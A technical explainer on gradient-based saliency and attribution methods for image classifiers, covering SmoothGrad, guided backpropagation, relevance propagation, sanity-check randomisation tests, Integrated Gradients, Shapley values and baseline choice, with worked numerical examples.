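$$

*SmoothGrad* suggests noise with a standard deviation σ of 10–20% of the pixel range, and reports little visible improvement beyond about 50 noisy copies of the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with σ at 5–20% and about 50 copies.

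For pixel values from 0 to 255, the suggested noise has a standard deviation of roughly 25 to 51, which makes the copies visibly grainy, so the map no longer describes tiny changes to the original photograph. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the average of the signed gradients estimates the exact gradient of the network's average score over noisy copies. The map shows how that average score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter in every copy. This interpretation fails if the software takes absolute values before averaging, because derivatives of 1 and −1 then average to 1 instead of 0.

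The two-pixel network shows what the averaging does to saturation. Its gradient is 1 for each pixel when the two values add up to less than 1, and 0 when they add up to more. The averaged gradient is therefore the probability that a noisy copy falls below that limit. With σ = 0.2, the results are:

| Pixel values | Output | Gradient for each pixel | Average over noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.92 |
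| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 |

SmoothGrad helps when the image is only just saturated. With both pixels white, about one noisy copy in 5,000 would have a nonzero gradient, so a run of 50 copies would almost certainly produce another black map.

Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye for a random sample of 200 images and found their method's maps more coherent than vanilla gradient maps, especially when the object stood against a uniform background. This is evidence that the maps look plausible, but a map can look better without matching the network more closely. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range, for instance to values brighter than white, which adds further noise to the map. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proves that a variant averaging squared gradients can give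 contradictory attributions for the same image when the noise level σ changes.

### Different gradients, same predictions

Smoothing assumes that the gradient contains the right information under the noise. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, question this. Take any function g of the image and add it to every class score. The softmax probabilities stay exactly the same:

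$$
\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_j e^{S_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{S_j}} = p_c
$$

Adding the same function g of the image to every class score before the softmax leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, but it adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each score. If g is 100 times the brightness of the top left pixel, the heatmap for every class could shrink to a single bright dot in that corner.

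This complicates the case for explaining class scores instead of probabilities, because a class score can contain a part that all classes share and that has no influence on the decision. Subtracting one class score from another removes the shared part, so this manipulation doesn't affect the gradient of "Samoyed minus white wolf". However, that gradient explains only why the network preferred one class to the other. g doesn't affect gradients of the training error either, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that a tiny, rapid ripple can change those gradients drastically while hardly changing the error.

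If gradients can be almost anything, it is puzzling that they so often resemble the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the class scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. If so, the gradient marks the changes that would make an image more typical of its class. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, with an extra penalty that made the rough model fit real images better or worse. The gradient maps were cleaner when the fit improved and noisier when it worsened.

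They also used the maps to pick out the least relevant pixels, replaced those with the image's average value and measured how much accuracy remained. On this test, gradients from the better-fitting networks explained an ordinary network better than its own gradients did. This would be odd if a gradient map described only one network's reasoning, so it suggests that the maps also reflect the photographs. The better fit lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

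Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using class score gradients for interpretation. Their proof shows that the scores can contain a large part shared by all classes, but not that ordinary training adds one. But the usual training error depends only on the probabilities, which the shared part doesn't change, so it does nothing directly to keep that part small.

### Do large gradients mark useful pixels?

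Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class. They trained a network and ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their gradient. They then made two new versions of the dataset, one that kept only the top k% of pixels and one that kept only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. Finally, they trained a new network on each version and compared the accuracies:

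$$
\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{top } k\%} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom } k\%}
$$

A positive result means large gradients mark the more informative pixels, and a random ranking would average zero. For simple networks without convolutions, the result was positive on photographs of house numbers but mostly no better than random on pictures of clothing. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning the pixels that would have been bright in the heatmap were worse for telling the classes apart than the dark ones.

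Retraining measures what a new network could learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the first network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other: a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and a pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the line pattern changed almost none of their predictions, but the gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

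When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the maps highlighted only the digit. They concluded that the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in *other* images, which they called feature leakage. They also proved that leakage happens in an idealised network with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. In that network, the gradient is equally large at every position where the evidence could appear and zero everywhere else.

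The gradient still correctly measures how small changes affect the score. A network that must recognise digits in either block may well respond to a faint extra stroke in the line pattern. But anyone who takes the bright area as the evidence for *this* prediction would be wrong about half of it.

Networks trained to withstand adversarial changes did much better. Their maps highlighted only the digit, and their DiffROAR results were positive on all four ordinary datasets.

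A popular variant multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, this product would be exactly what each pixel adds to it. The method does poorly in real networks, and it can never highlight a black object when the software codes black as zero, because the product is zero. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) measured how well such attributions correlate with changes in the network's output when pixels are removed. The two values reported for ResNet-50 were 0.012 and −0.001, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and the correlation never exceeded 0.14 for seven other networks.

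### Small changes to the image

The fluctuations that make gradient maps noisy also make them unstable. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, compared maps for 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs before and after changes that people could hardly see. The predicted class stayed the same, and the network's confidence barely changed. After random changes, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels overlapped with the original 1,000 by less than 30% on average. This held for vanilla gradient and for two methods that use a baseline. Random changes mostly preserved the broad shape of the maps, but changes designed to disrupt the maps altered them more. In one photograph of a truck, the highlighted area moved to a cloud above it.

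Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. Two scans that look identical and receive the same diagnosis could have different heatmaps, which would lead the doctor to biopsy different places.

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that each map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at its own image, and that the maps differ because this sensitivity differs between images. A weighted sum would not have this problem, because its gradient is the same everywhere.

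In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that two images that look alike to a person may not be alike for the network, so the usual tests of stability count a weakness of the network against the attribution method. They propose comparing maps only for nearby images with the same predicted class and similar class scores, and they train a second network to generate such images. To test this, they trained a good and a bad network on each of three datasets (with 83.9% and 56.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, for example). An existing measure of stability ranked the attribution methods differently for the good and the bad network, while the new measure gave the same ranking for both.

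The consistent ranking supports their claim that the new measure depends less on the quality of the network. But it doesn't refute the findings of Ghorbani and colleagues. Their altered images kept the same class and nearly the same confidence, so many of them might count as similar under the new definition too. The doctor also has the same problem whether the method or the network is at fault.

Stability is not enough either, because a stable heatmap can still be inaccurate. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method in Kiourti and colleagues' comparison but had the lowest fidelity, a measure of how well the attributions for a group of pixels match the change in the score when those pixels are replaced. In the extreme case, a map that gave every pixel of every image the same value would be perfectly stable but useless for identifying which pixels affect the score.

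If the instability comes from the network, changing the training should help, and some evidence suggests it does. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) makes attributions more stable by limiting how sharply the network's function curves. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that adversarial training gives sharper saliency maps that are sometimes still unstable, and that also smoothing the feature maps makes the saliency maps more coherent. Both methods produce a different network, so they cannot explain a decision the original network already made. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead processes the attributions so that image changes below a certain size cannot alter the resulting map.

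## Altered backward passes and the randomisation test

Another way to get a cleaner map is to change the backward calculation without changing the network. Some methods alter only what happens at each ReLU, and others replace the derivative with a different quantity. Many of the resulting maps show crisp outlines of the object. In tests, some of these outlines hardly changed when random numbers replaced many of the network's learned weights.

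### Three rules for one ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find the image pattern that activates one position in a feature map. The method sets all other responses in that layer to zero and runs the network's operations in reverse until it reaches the pixels. At max pooling, it puts each value back where the maximum was in the forward pass. It then sets negative values to zero, because the feature maps it reconstructs contain none, and applies the layer's filters in flipped form. Simonyan and colleagues showed that these steps amount to backpropagation with a different rule at the ReLU.

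DeconvNet works poorly for the late layers of a network without max pooling, because there are no recorded positions to use. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built such a network in *Striving for Simplicity*, so they combined DeconvNet's rule with the plain gradient's and called the result guided backpropagation.

Let z be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass and R the signal that reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass. The plain gradient lets R through where z is positive. DeconvNet lets it through where R itself is positive, and guided backpropagation requires both. For four units, the values might be:

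$$
z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.5 \\ 1.1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The three methods then pass on these signals:

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{plain gradient}}
\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0 \\ 1.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{DeconvNet}}
\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{guided backpropagation}}
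$$

DeconvNet keeps the 1.1 although that unit was off and had no effect on the output. Both altered methods drop the −0.5, which belongs to a unit that was on and lowering the score. Springenberg and colleagues dropped such signals on purpose, to show more clearly what activates a unit, and they note that neither method computes a true gradient.

The photographs that most strongly activated one late feature map seemed to have little in common, but Zeiler and Fergus could see from the reconstructions that the map responded to grass in the background. They also noticed artefacts in the reconstructions from AlexNet's second layer and traced them to the large steps of the first-layer filters. A version with smaller filters and smaller steps was more accurate.

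The missing negative signals do matter when explaining a class score. Suppose one pixel feeds two units, A and B, each with a weight of 1, and both are on. The score for "cat" is 3A − 2B and the score for "dog" is −4A + 3B. Brightening the pixel slightly raises "cat" and lowers "dog" by the same amount, so the gradients are 1 and −1. Guided backpropagation discards the −2 and the −4 and gives the pixel a value of 3 for both classes.

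### Relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, do not use derivatives at all. Their method, often shortened to LRP, treats the class score as an amount to divide up. It gives the whole score to the output unit as "relevance", and each unit then distributes its relevance among its inputs until everything has reached the pixels. The guiding principle is conservation, meaning that the total stays the same in every layer:

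$$
f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}
$$

Many ways of dividing the relevance satisfy conservation, and some are poor explanations. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The relevances still add up to the score, but every input appears to support the prediction, including those that counted against it.

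Their basic rule keeps the signs. If input i has the value $x_i$ and reaches unit j through the weight $w_{ij}$, it contributes $x_i w_{ij}$ to the unit's sum $z_j$, which also includes the bias $b_j$. The input receives the same fraction of the unit's relevance:

$$
R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j
$$

The fractions become huge when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. With contributions of 4 and −3.9 and no bias, a unit with a relevance of 6 would pass on 240 and −234. Adding a small constant ε to the magnitude of the denominator prevents this but loses some of the relevance.

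Another remedy is to handle positive and negative contributions separately. The positive-only rule, also called the z⁺ rule, divides all the relevance among the inputs with positive contributions:

$$
R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\max(0,\, x_i w_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\, x_k w_{kj})} R_j
$$

A more general version multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts the negative shares multiplied by β, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. Here is how a unit with a relevance of 6 and no bias divides it between inputs that contribute 4 and −1:

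| Rule | Input contributing 4 | Input contributing −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 | −2 |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | 6 | 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 12 | −6 |

Each row adds up to 6. The positive-only rule gives clean maps, but under it nothing in the image can count against a class with a positive score, which is the weakness Bach and colleagues described in their counterexample.

Biases also absorb relevance under the basic rule, so a unit passes on only the fraction $1 - b_j / z_j$ of its relevance. In the two-pixel network with both pixels white, the hidden unit is off, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the final bias. The fraction is 1 − 1/1 = 0, and both pixels receive nothing, as they did from the gradient. The two results agree because, in networks built from weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the pixel value.

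Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share of the relevance to go back to the inputs. Dividing it equally among the inputs at both layers gives each pixel of the two-pixel network a relevance of 0.5, but it also sends relevance through a hidden unit whose response was zero.

### Randomising weights and labels

By 2018 there were many attribution methods, and people often chose between them by how good the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, also produces attractive maps. An edge detector uses no network or training data, so it can't explain a prediction. They proposed two tests to identify attribution methods that are similarly uninformative.

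In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the class scores and working down towards the pixels. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps, after which no trained weights remained. After each step they computed a new map for the same image and compared it with the original. The map should change if it depends on what the network has learned. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

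In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. This test used smaller networks and small greyscale images of handwritten digits and clothing.

They measured similarity in several ways, including rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The results differed sharply between methods:

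- **Vanilla gradient** passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which scores regions using the last convolutional feature maps.
- **Guided backpropagation** failed. Its maps stayed the same while the weights became random, and after training on shuffled labels they still highlighted most of the digit. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM maps, failed too.
- **Gradient × input** and Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients between a baseline and the image, gave mixed results. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several steps of randomisation. However, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random.

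The mixed result shows how much depends on the way software draws a map. The maps from before and after randomisation show the same bird if only the size of the attributions is drawn, but they look different once the signs are included.

Adebayo and colleagues also tried guided backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The maps for the trained network and for the same network with random weights were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor who found the first convincing would have had equal reason to trust the second.

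Guided backpropagation's failure is slightly less complete than reported. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a software bug had kept these maps identical even when the early layers were random. In a correct implementation, changes to the early layers alter the map, but changes to the last layers still don't.

### Why the maps look like edge detection

Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a network that has one filter, a ReLU and a sum over the responses. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which ReLUs around it are on. In an area of uniform brightness, these ReLUs are all on or all off, so all the pixels there have the same derivative. The derivatives change at an edge because a different pattern of ReLUs is on there.

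A single row of pixels is enough to show this. The example below uses an arbitrary, untrained filter, (2, 1, −4), and a row with a bright stripe on a dark background.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter response | | −1 | −33 | −25 | −9 | 23 | 15 | −1 | |
| Derivative of the score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −3 | −4 | 0 |

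Only the filter responses at positions 6 and 7 pass through the ReLU, so the map marks only the right-hand edge of the stripe. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in a stack of many convolutional layers.

Another reason some methods reproduce the image is that they multiply by the pixel value, so the black background of a handwritten digit always gets an attribution of zero. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers, the structure of the image still dominated the result.

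Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved a stronger result for guided backpropagation. In a network with one convolutional layer of random filters followed by random weights, the map is approximately the input image, regardless of the class being explained.

For example, if a patch of two pixels has the values (1, 0) and four filters have the weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), only the first two filters respond positively to the patch. Their average is (1, 0), which is the patch itself. The same happens with many random filters, because those that respond positively all contain some of the patch, and their differences cancel out in the average.

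The true gradient doesn't reproduce the image. It multiplies each active filter by a later weight, and about half of these weights are negative, so the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, which leaves something close to a plain average of the active filters. DeconvNet also drops these weights but includes filters that were off, so its map is noise in this simple network. With max pooling, the recorded positions mostly select the filters that were on, so DeconvNet also recovers the image.

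Small filters make this recovery easy. Nie and colleagues estimate that roughly a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours are enough for an accurate copy. In their experiments, 64 random filters gave a better picture of a cat than 70,000 hidden units in a network without convolutions.

Training changes the map but doesn't make it depend on the class. Filters in a trained VGG-16 don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so the map shows a partial copy of the image. Nie and colleagues found that this filtering happens in the convolutional layers, and that random weights in the final layers left the map almost unchanged. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the maps from DeconvNet and guided backpropagation stayed nearly the same.

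### Relevance that forgets its class

Positive-only relevance propagation has a related problem, but for a different reason. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a table of shares, and none of the shares is negative. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a long product of such tables has almost the same effect on any starting point. Suppose a layer has two units, and each layer below it redistributes relevance with these invented shares:

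$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}
$$

An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.571, 0.429 | 0.571, 0.429 |

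Each layer mixes the relevance further, and only negative numbers could undo the mixing. After ten layers the two explanations differ by less than 0.00001. In real networks the shares change from layer to layer, and convolutional layers mix more slowly because each filter covers only a small area, but the explanations still tend to converge.

Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The affected methods produced almost identical maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class. In a photograph showing both a cat and a dog, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked nearly the same. The version with α = 2 and β = 1 also lost information about the class, although it subtracts negative shares.

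The two methods that avoided the problem were the basic rule, which behaves like gradient × input, and Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT, which compares each response with its value for a baseline image. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other. Sixt and colleagues found that removing this interaction made DeepLIFT's maps insensitive to the class too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause.

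A common compromise uses the basic rule in the final layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. In VGG-16, randomising the weights mainly changes how bright each area of its maps is, while the fine detail stays the same.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the flaw because images in standard datasets usually show one object, so nobody compares the maps for two objects, and because an odd map can always be blamed on the network. They also accept that the flaw may not matter everywhere. For example, some researchers use these maps to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where small local features predict the disease and there is little conflicting evidence.

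*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the maps from these altered methods as representing the input information that the network used, rather than a score for each input. This fits the partial copies of the image that Nie and colleagues found. But such a map would still not show which evidence favoured "cat" over "dog".

### Objections to the test

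In 2021, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that Adebayo and colleagues had not separated the effect of the attribution method from the effect of the task. If the object is the only thing in an image that varies, two very different networks may both be sensitive to it, and their similar maps could both be correct. Using simple tasks they designed, Yona and Greenfeld found that some of the original conclusions may reflect the images more than the methods.

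Alexander Binder and colleagues (2023) raised two further objections. First, a program that returned useless maps of fresh random numbers every time would get a perfect result, because its maps would never resemble each other. Second, while only the top layers have been randomised, the lower layers still respond to the image as before, and channels with large responses are still likely to contribute strongly to the score, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. They also found that the test ranks methods differently from measures of faithfulness, and concluded that it should not be used for ranking.

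Anna Hedström and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test with two new versions. One averages over noisy copies to reduce the influence of noise in the maps. The other checks whether a map becomes more complex once all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps with each other.

These objections are convincing against using the test to rank methods, and Adebayo and colleagues presented it as a check to make before using a method. But the objections are a much weaker defence of guided backpropagation or the positive-only rule. Nie and Sixt compared classes in a trained network with all its weights intact, so the order of randomisation is irrelevant to their comparisons. When a photograph contains a cat and a dog in different places, the task can't explain why both classes get the same map.

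*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) locates the loss more precisely. It describes a backward pass as a distribution over paths from the class score to the pixels, and measures the distance between two such distributions. The distance rose sharply as soon as the first layer was randomised. Yet for one form of relevance propagation on a vision transformer, the maps before and after full randomisation still had a rank correlation of 0.45. The calculation had changed, but adding up the paths at each pixel hid most of the difference from anyone who sees only the heatmap.

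Even a method that passes the test can give a map that looks meaningful without any training. Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, studied networks with an added rule, inspired by the Game of Life, in which neighbouring values regulate each response. They compared the average size of the gradient on a handwritten digit with its size on the background. Converted from their logarithmic scale, the ratios for convolutional networks were roughly:

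| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 | 3 |
| With the added rule | 8 | 13 |

The ordinary network's maps were most strongly centred on the digit before training, so Cohen and Gilmore also tested the networks by replacing pixels with noise. Noise on the digit lowered the trained ordinary network's accuracy to 74.4%, and noise on the same number of background pixels lowered it to 67.0%. This network therefore depended at least as much on the background, although its gradient was three times as large on the digit. The network with the added rule scored 60.5% with noise on the digit and 96.3% with noise on the background, which suggests that it does rely on the digit. A network with the same rule but no convolutions also had maps centred on the digit, but its gradient came entirely from the fixed rule, and noise on the background lowered its accuracy more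 than noise on the digit did.

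## Dividing the score among the pixels: integrated gradients and Shapley values

The plain gradient gives both white pixels of the two-pixel network a value of zero, although together they raise the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values start from that rise. Both methods compare the image x with a baseline x′ and divide the difference between their class scores among the pixels, so that the attributions add up to it:

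$$
\sum_i R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x')
$$

This property is called completeness. It puts attributions in the same units as the class score, so a pixel with an attribution of 4 is assigned 4 points of the score. But it doesn't determine how to divide the score among the pixels. In the two-pixel network, attributions of 0.9 and 0.1 would add up to 1, and so would 5 and −4.

### From the baseline to the image

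Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed fading the image in from the baseline. With a black baseline, the series begins with a black picture, continues with darkened versions of the photograph and ends with the photograph itself. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over this series and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's total change:

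$$
R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha
$$

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total rise.

In the two-pixel network, both pixels have the value α along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output is 2α until α reaches 0.5, and then it stays at 1. Each pixel has a gradient of 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so its average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in the pixel's value, which is 1, gives an attribution of 0.5. The white pixels get credit because the path includes points where the output is still rising.

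Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact result, and they recommend using completeness as a check. With only five steps (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), each pixel of the two-pixel network would get 0.4, for a total of 0.8 instead of 1, which indicates that five steps are too few.

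### Axioms in place of a ground truth

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find a test on real images that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the network or of the test itself. They turned to axioms, which are properties that any good method should have. Besides completeness, they propose these:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the image and the baseline differ in one pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets a nonzero attribution. |
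| Dummy | A pixel that never affects the score gets zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every possible image get the same attributions. |
| Linearity | If a network's score is a weighted sum of two other networks' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. |
| Symmetry | Two pixels with interchangeable roles and equal values, in both the image and the baseline, get equal attributions. |

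The plain gradient violates sensitivity because of saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT avoids that problem but violates implementation invariance. It replaces the derivative at each ReLU with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. In the two-pixel network, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5 and each pixel again gets 0.5. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs dozens.

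The ratios depend on how a network arranges its calculation. A simplified version of an example from Sundararajan and colleagues has two networks:

$$
f = \max(0,\; x_1 - 1 - x_2), \qquad g = \max\big(0,\; \max(0,\, x_1 - 1) - x_2\big)
$$

f and g have the same output for all inputs of zero or more. At the input (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT gives the same values for f but 2 and −1 for g. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that layer-wise relevance propagation also violates this axiom. Whether a violation is a fault depends on the purpose. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) allows that one could want attributions that depend on how a network is built, and someone studying its inner workings might.

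Integrating the gradients along any path from the baseline to the image gives attributions that satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. For example, one could brighten the first pixel fully before changing the second. In the two-pixel network, the first pixel would then get the whole score of 1 and the second would get 0. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight path is the only single path that also satisfies symmetry. Averages over several paths can satisfy all the axioms too, and the Shapley value is one of these averages.

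### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. For an image, the pixels are the members. One starts from the baseline, switches the pixels to their actual values one at a time and credits each pixel with the change in the score when its turn comes. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

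$$
\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]
$$

N is the set of all d pixels, and v(S) is the score when the pixels in S have their actual values and the rest are missing, which here means that they have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pixels in S come before pixel i. The two-pixel network has only two orders:

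| Order | Credit for pixel 1 | Credit for pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1, then pixel 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pixel 2, then pixel 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here but can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). The first input is always the smaller one on the straight path, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full 1. Under Shapley's rule, whichever input comes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.5 when averaged over both orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

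Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for images. For an image of 10,000 pixels (100 × 100), a single order takes about 10,000 runs of the network, and the number of orders has more than 35,000 digits. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced approximations called SHAP. One of them, Kernel SHAP, switches off random subsets of features, records the network's output for each subset and uses regression to fit a weighted sum with one term per feature. Lundberg and Lee derived the subset weights that make this regression give the exact Shapley values when it is run on all subsets. With ten features, a subset of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Another approximation, Deep SHAP, builds on DeepLIFT and is faster.

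They also define "missing" differently. In SHAP, v(S) is the network's average output over all possible images that match the original at the pixels in S. This average is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee offer two approximations. One fills in the missing pixels from other images, treating them as independent of the known pixels. The other replaces the missing pixels with their average values.

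The choice matters because neighbouring pixels are strongly related. Suppose two pixels are equal in every image of a dataset, and the network uses only the first. Under the exact definition, the second pixel still gets half the credit, because its value reveals the first pixel's value. Under the independence shortcut, it correctly gets none. But the shortcut requires running the network on images in which the two pixels differ, and the network was not trained on any images like that. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such unnatural images could distort Shapley values.

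### What an equal split hides

For the two-pixel network, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all give each pixel 0.5. The attributions from Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also match each other for two other simple networks, one that averages the pixels and one that multiplies them. The multiplication example comes from *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

| Network | Output with one white pixel | Output with two white pixels | Attributions |
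|---|---|---|---|
| Either pixel is enough: $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Average: $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both pixels are necessary: $x_1 x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

If one pixel turned black, the output would stay the same in the first network, fall by half in the second and drop to zero in the third. Reading "0.5" as "half of the score would go" is correct only for the average. Equal attributions for a dog's two ears in a photograph don't show whether the network needed both ears or whether one would have been enough. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

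### Compared with what?

Both methods also depend on the baseline. Consider a small contrast detector, $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, and an image with a white pixel on the left and a black one on the right. The output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives these attributions:

| Baseline | White pixel | Black pixel |
|---|---|---|
| All black | 1 | 0 |
| All mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All white | 0 | 1 |

A contrast between two pixels depends on both of them. But integrated gradients assigns zero to any pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, where a black baseline left the black parts of the animal unhighlighted. A baseline of any other solid colour likewise assigns zero to pixels of that colour.

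The article also gives a medical example. A blood sugar level of zero is a real measurement rather than a missing one, and it would be fatal. Yet against a baseline of zero, it would get no credit for a prediction of high risk.

Other baselines also have weaknesses. A blurred copy of the image favours fine detail, since smooth areas hardly change when blurred. Random noise can match some pixels by chance, so one has to average over many noisy baselines. Averaging over photographs from the training set avoids a fixed colour but needs more computation before the attributions stabilise. The article compares these options without finding a best one.

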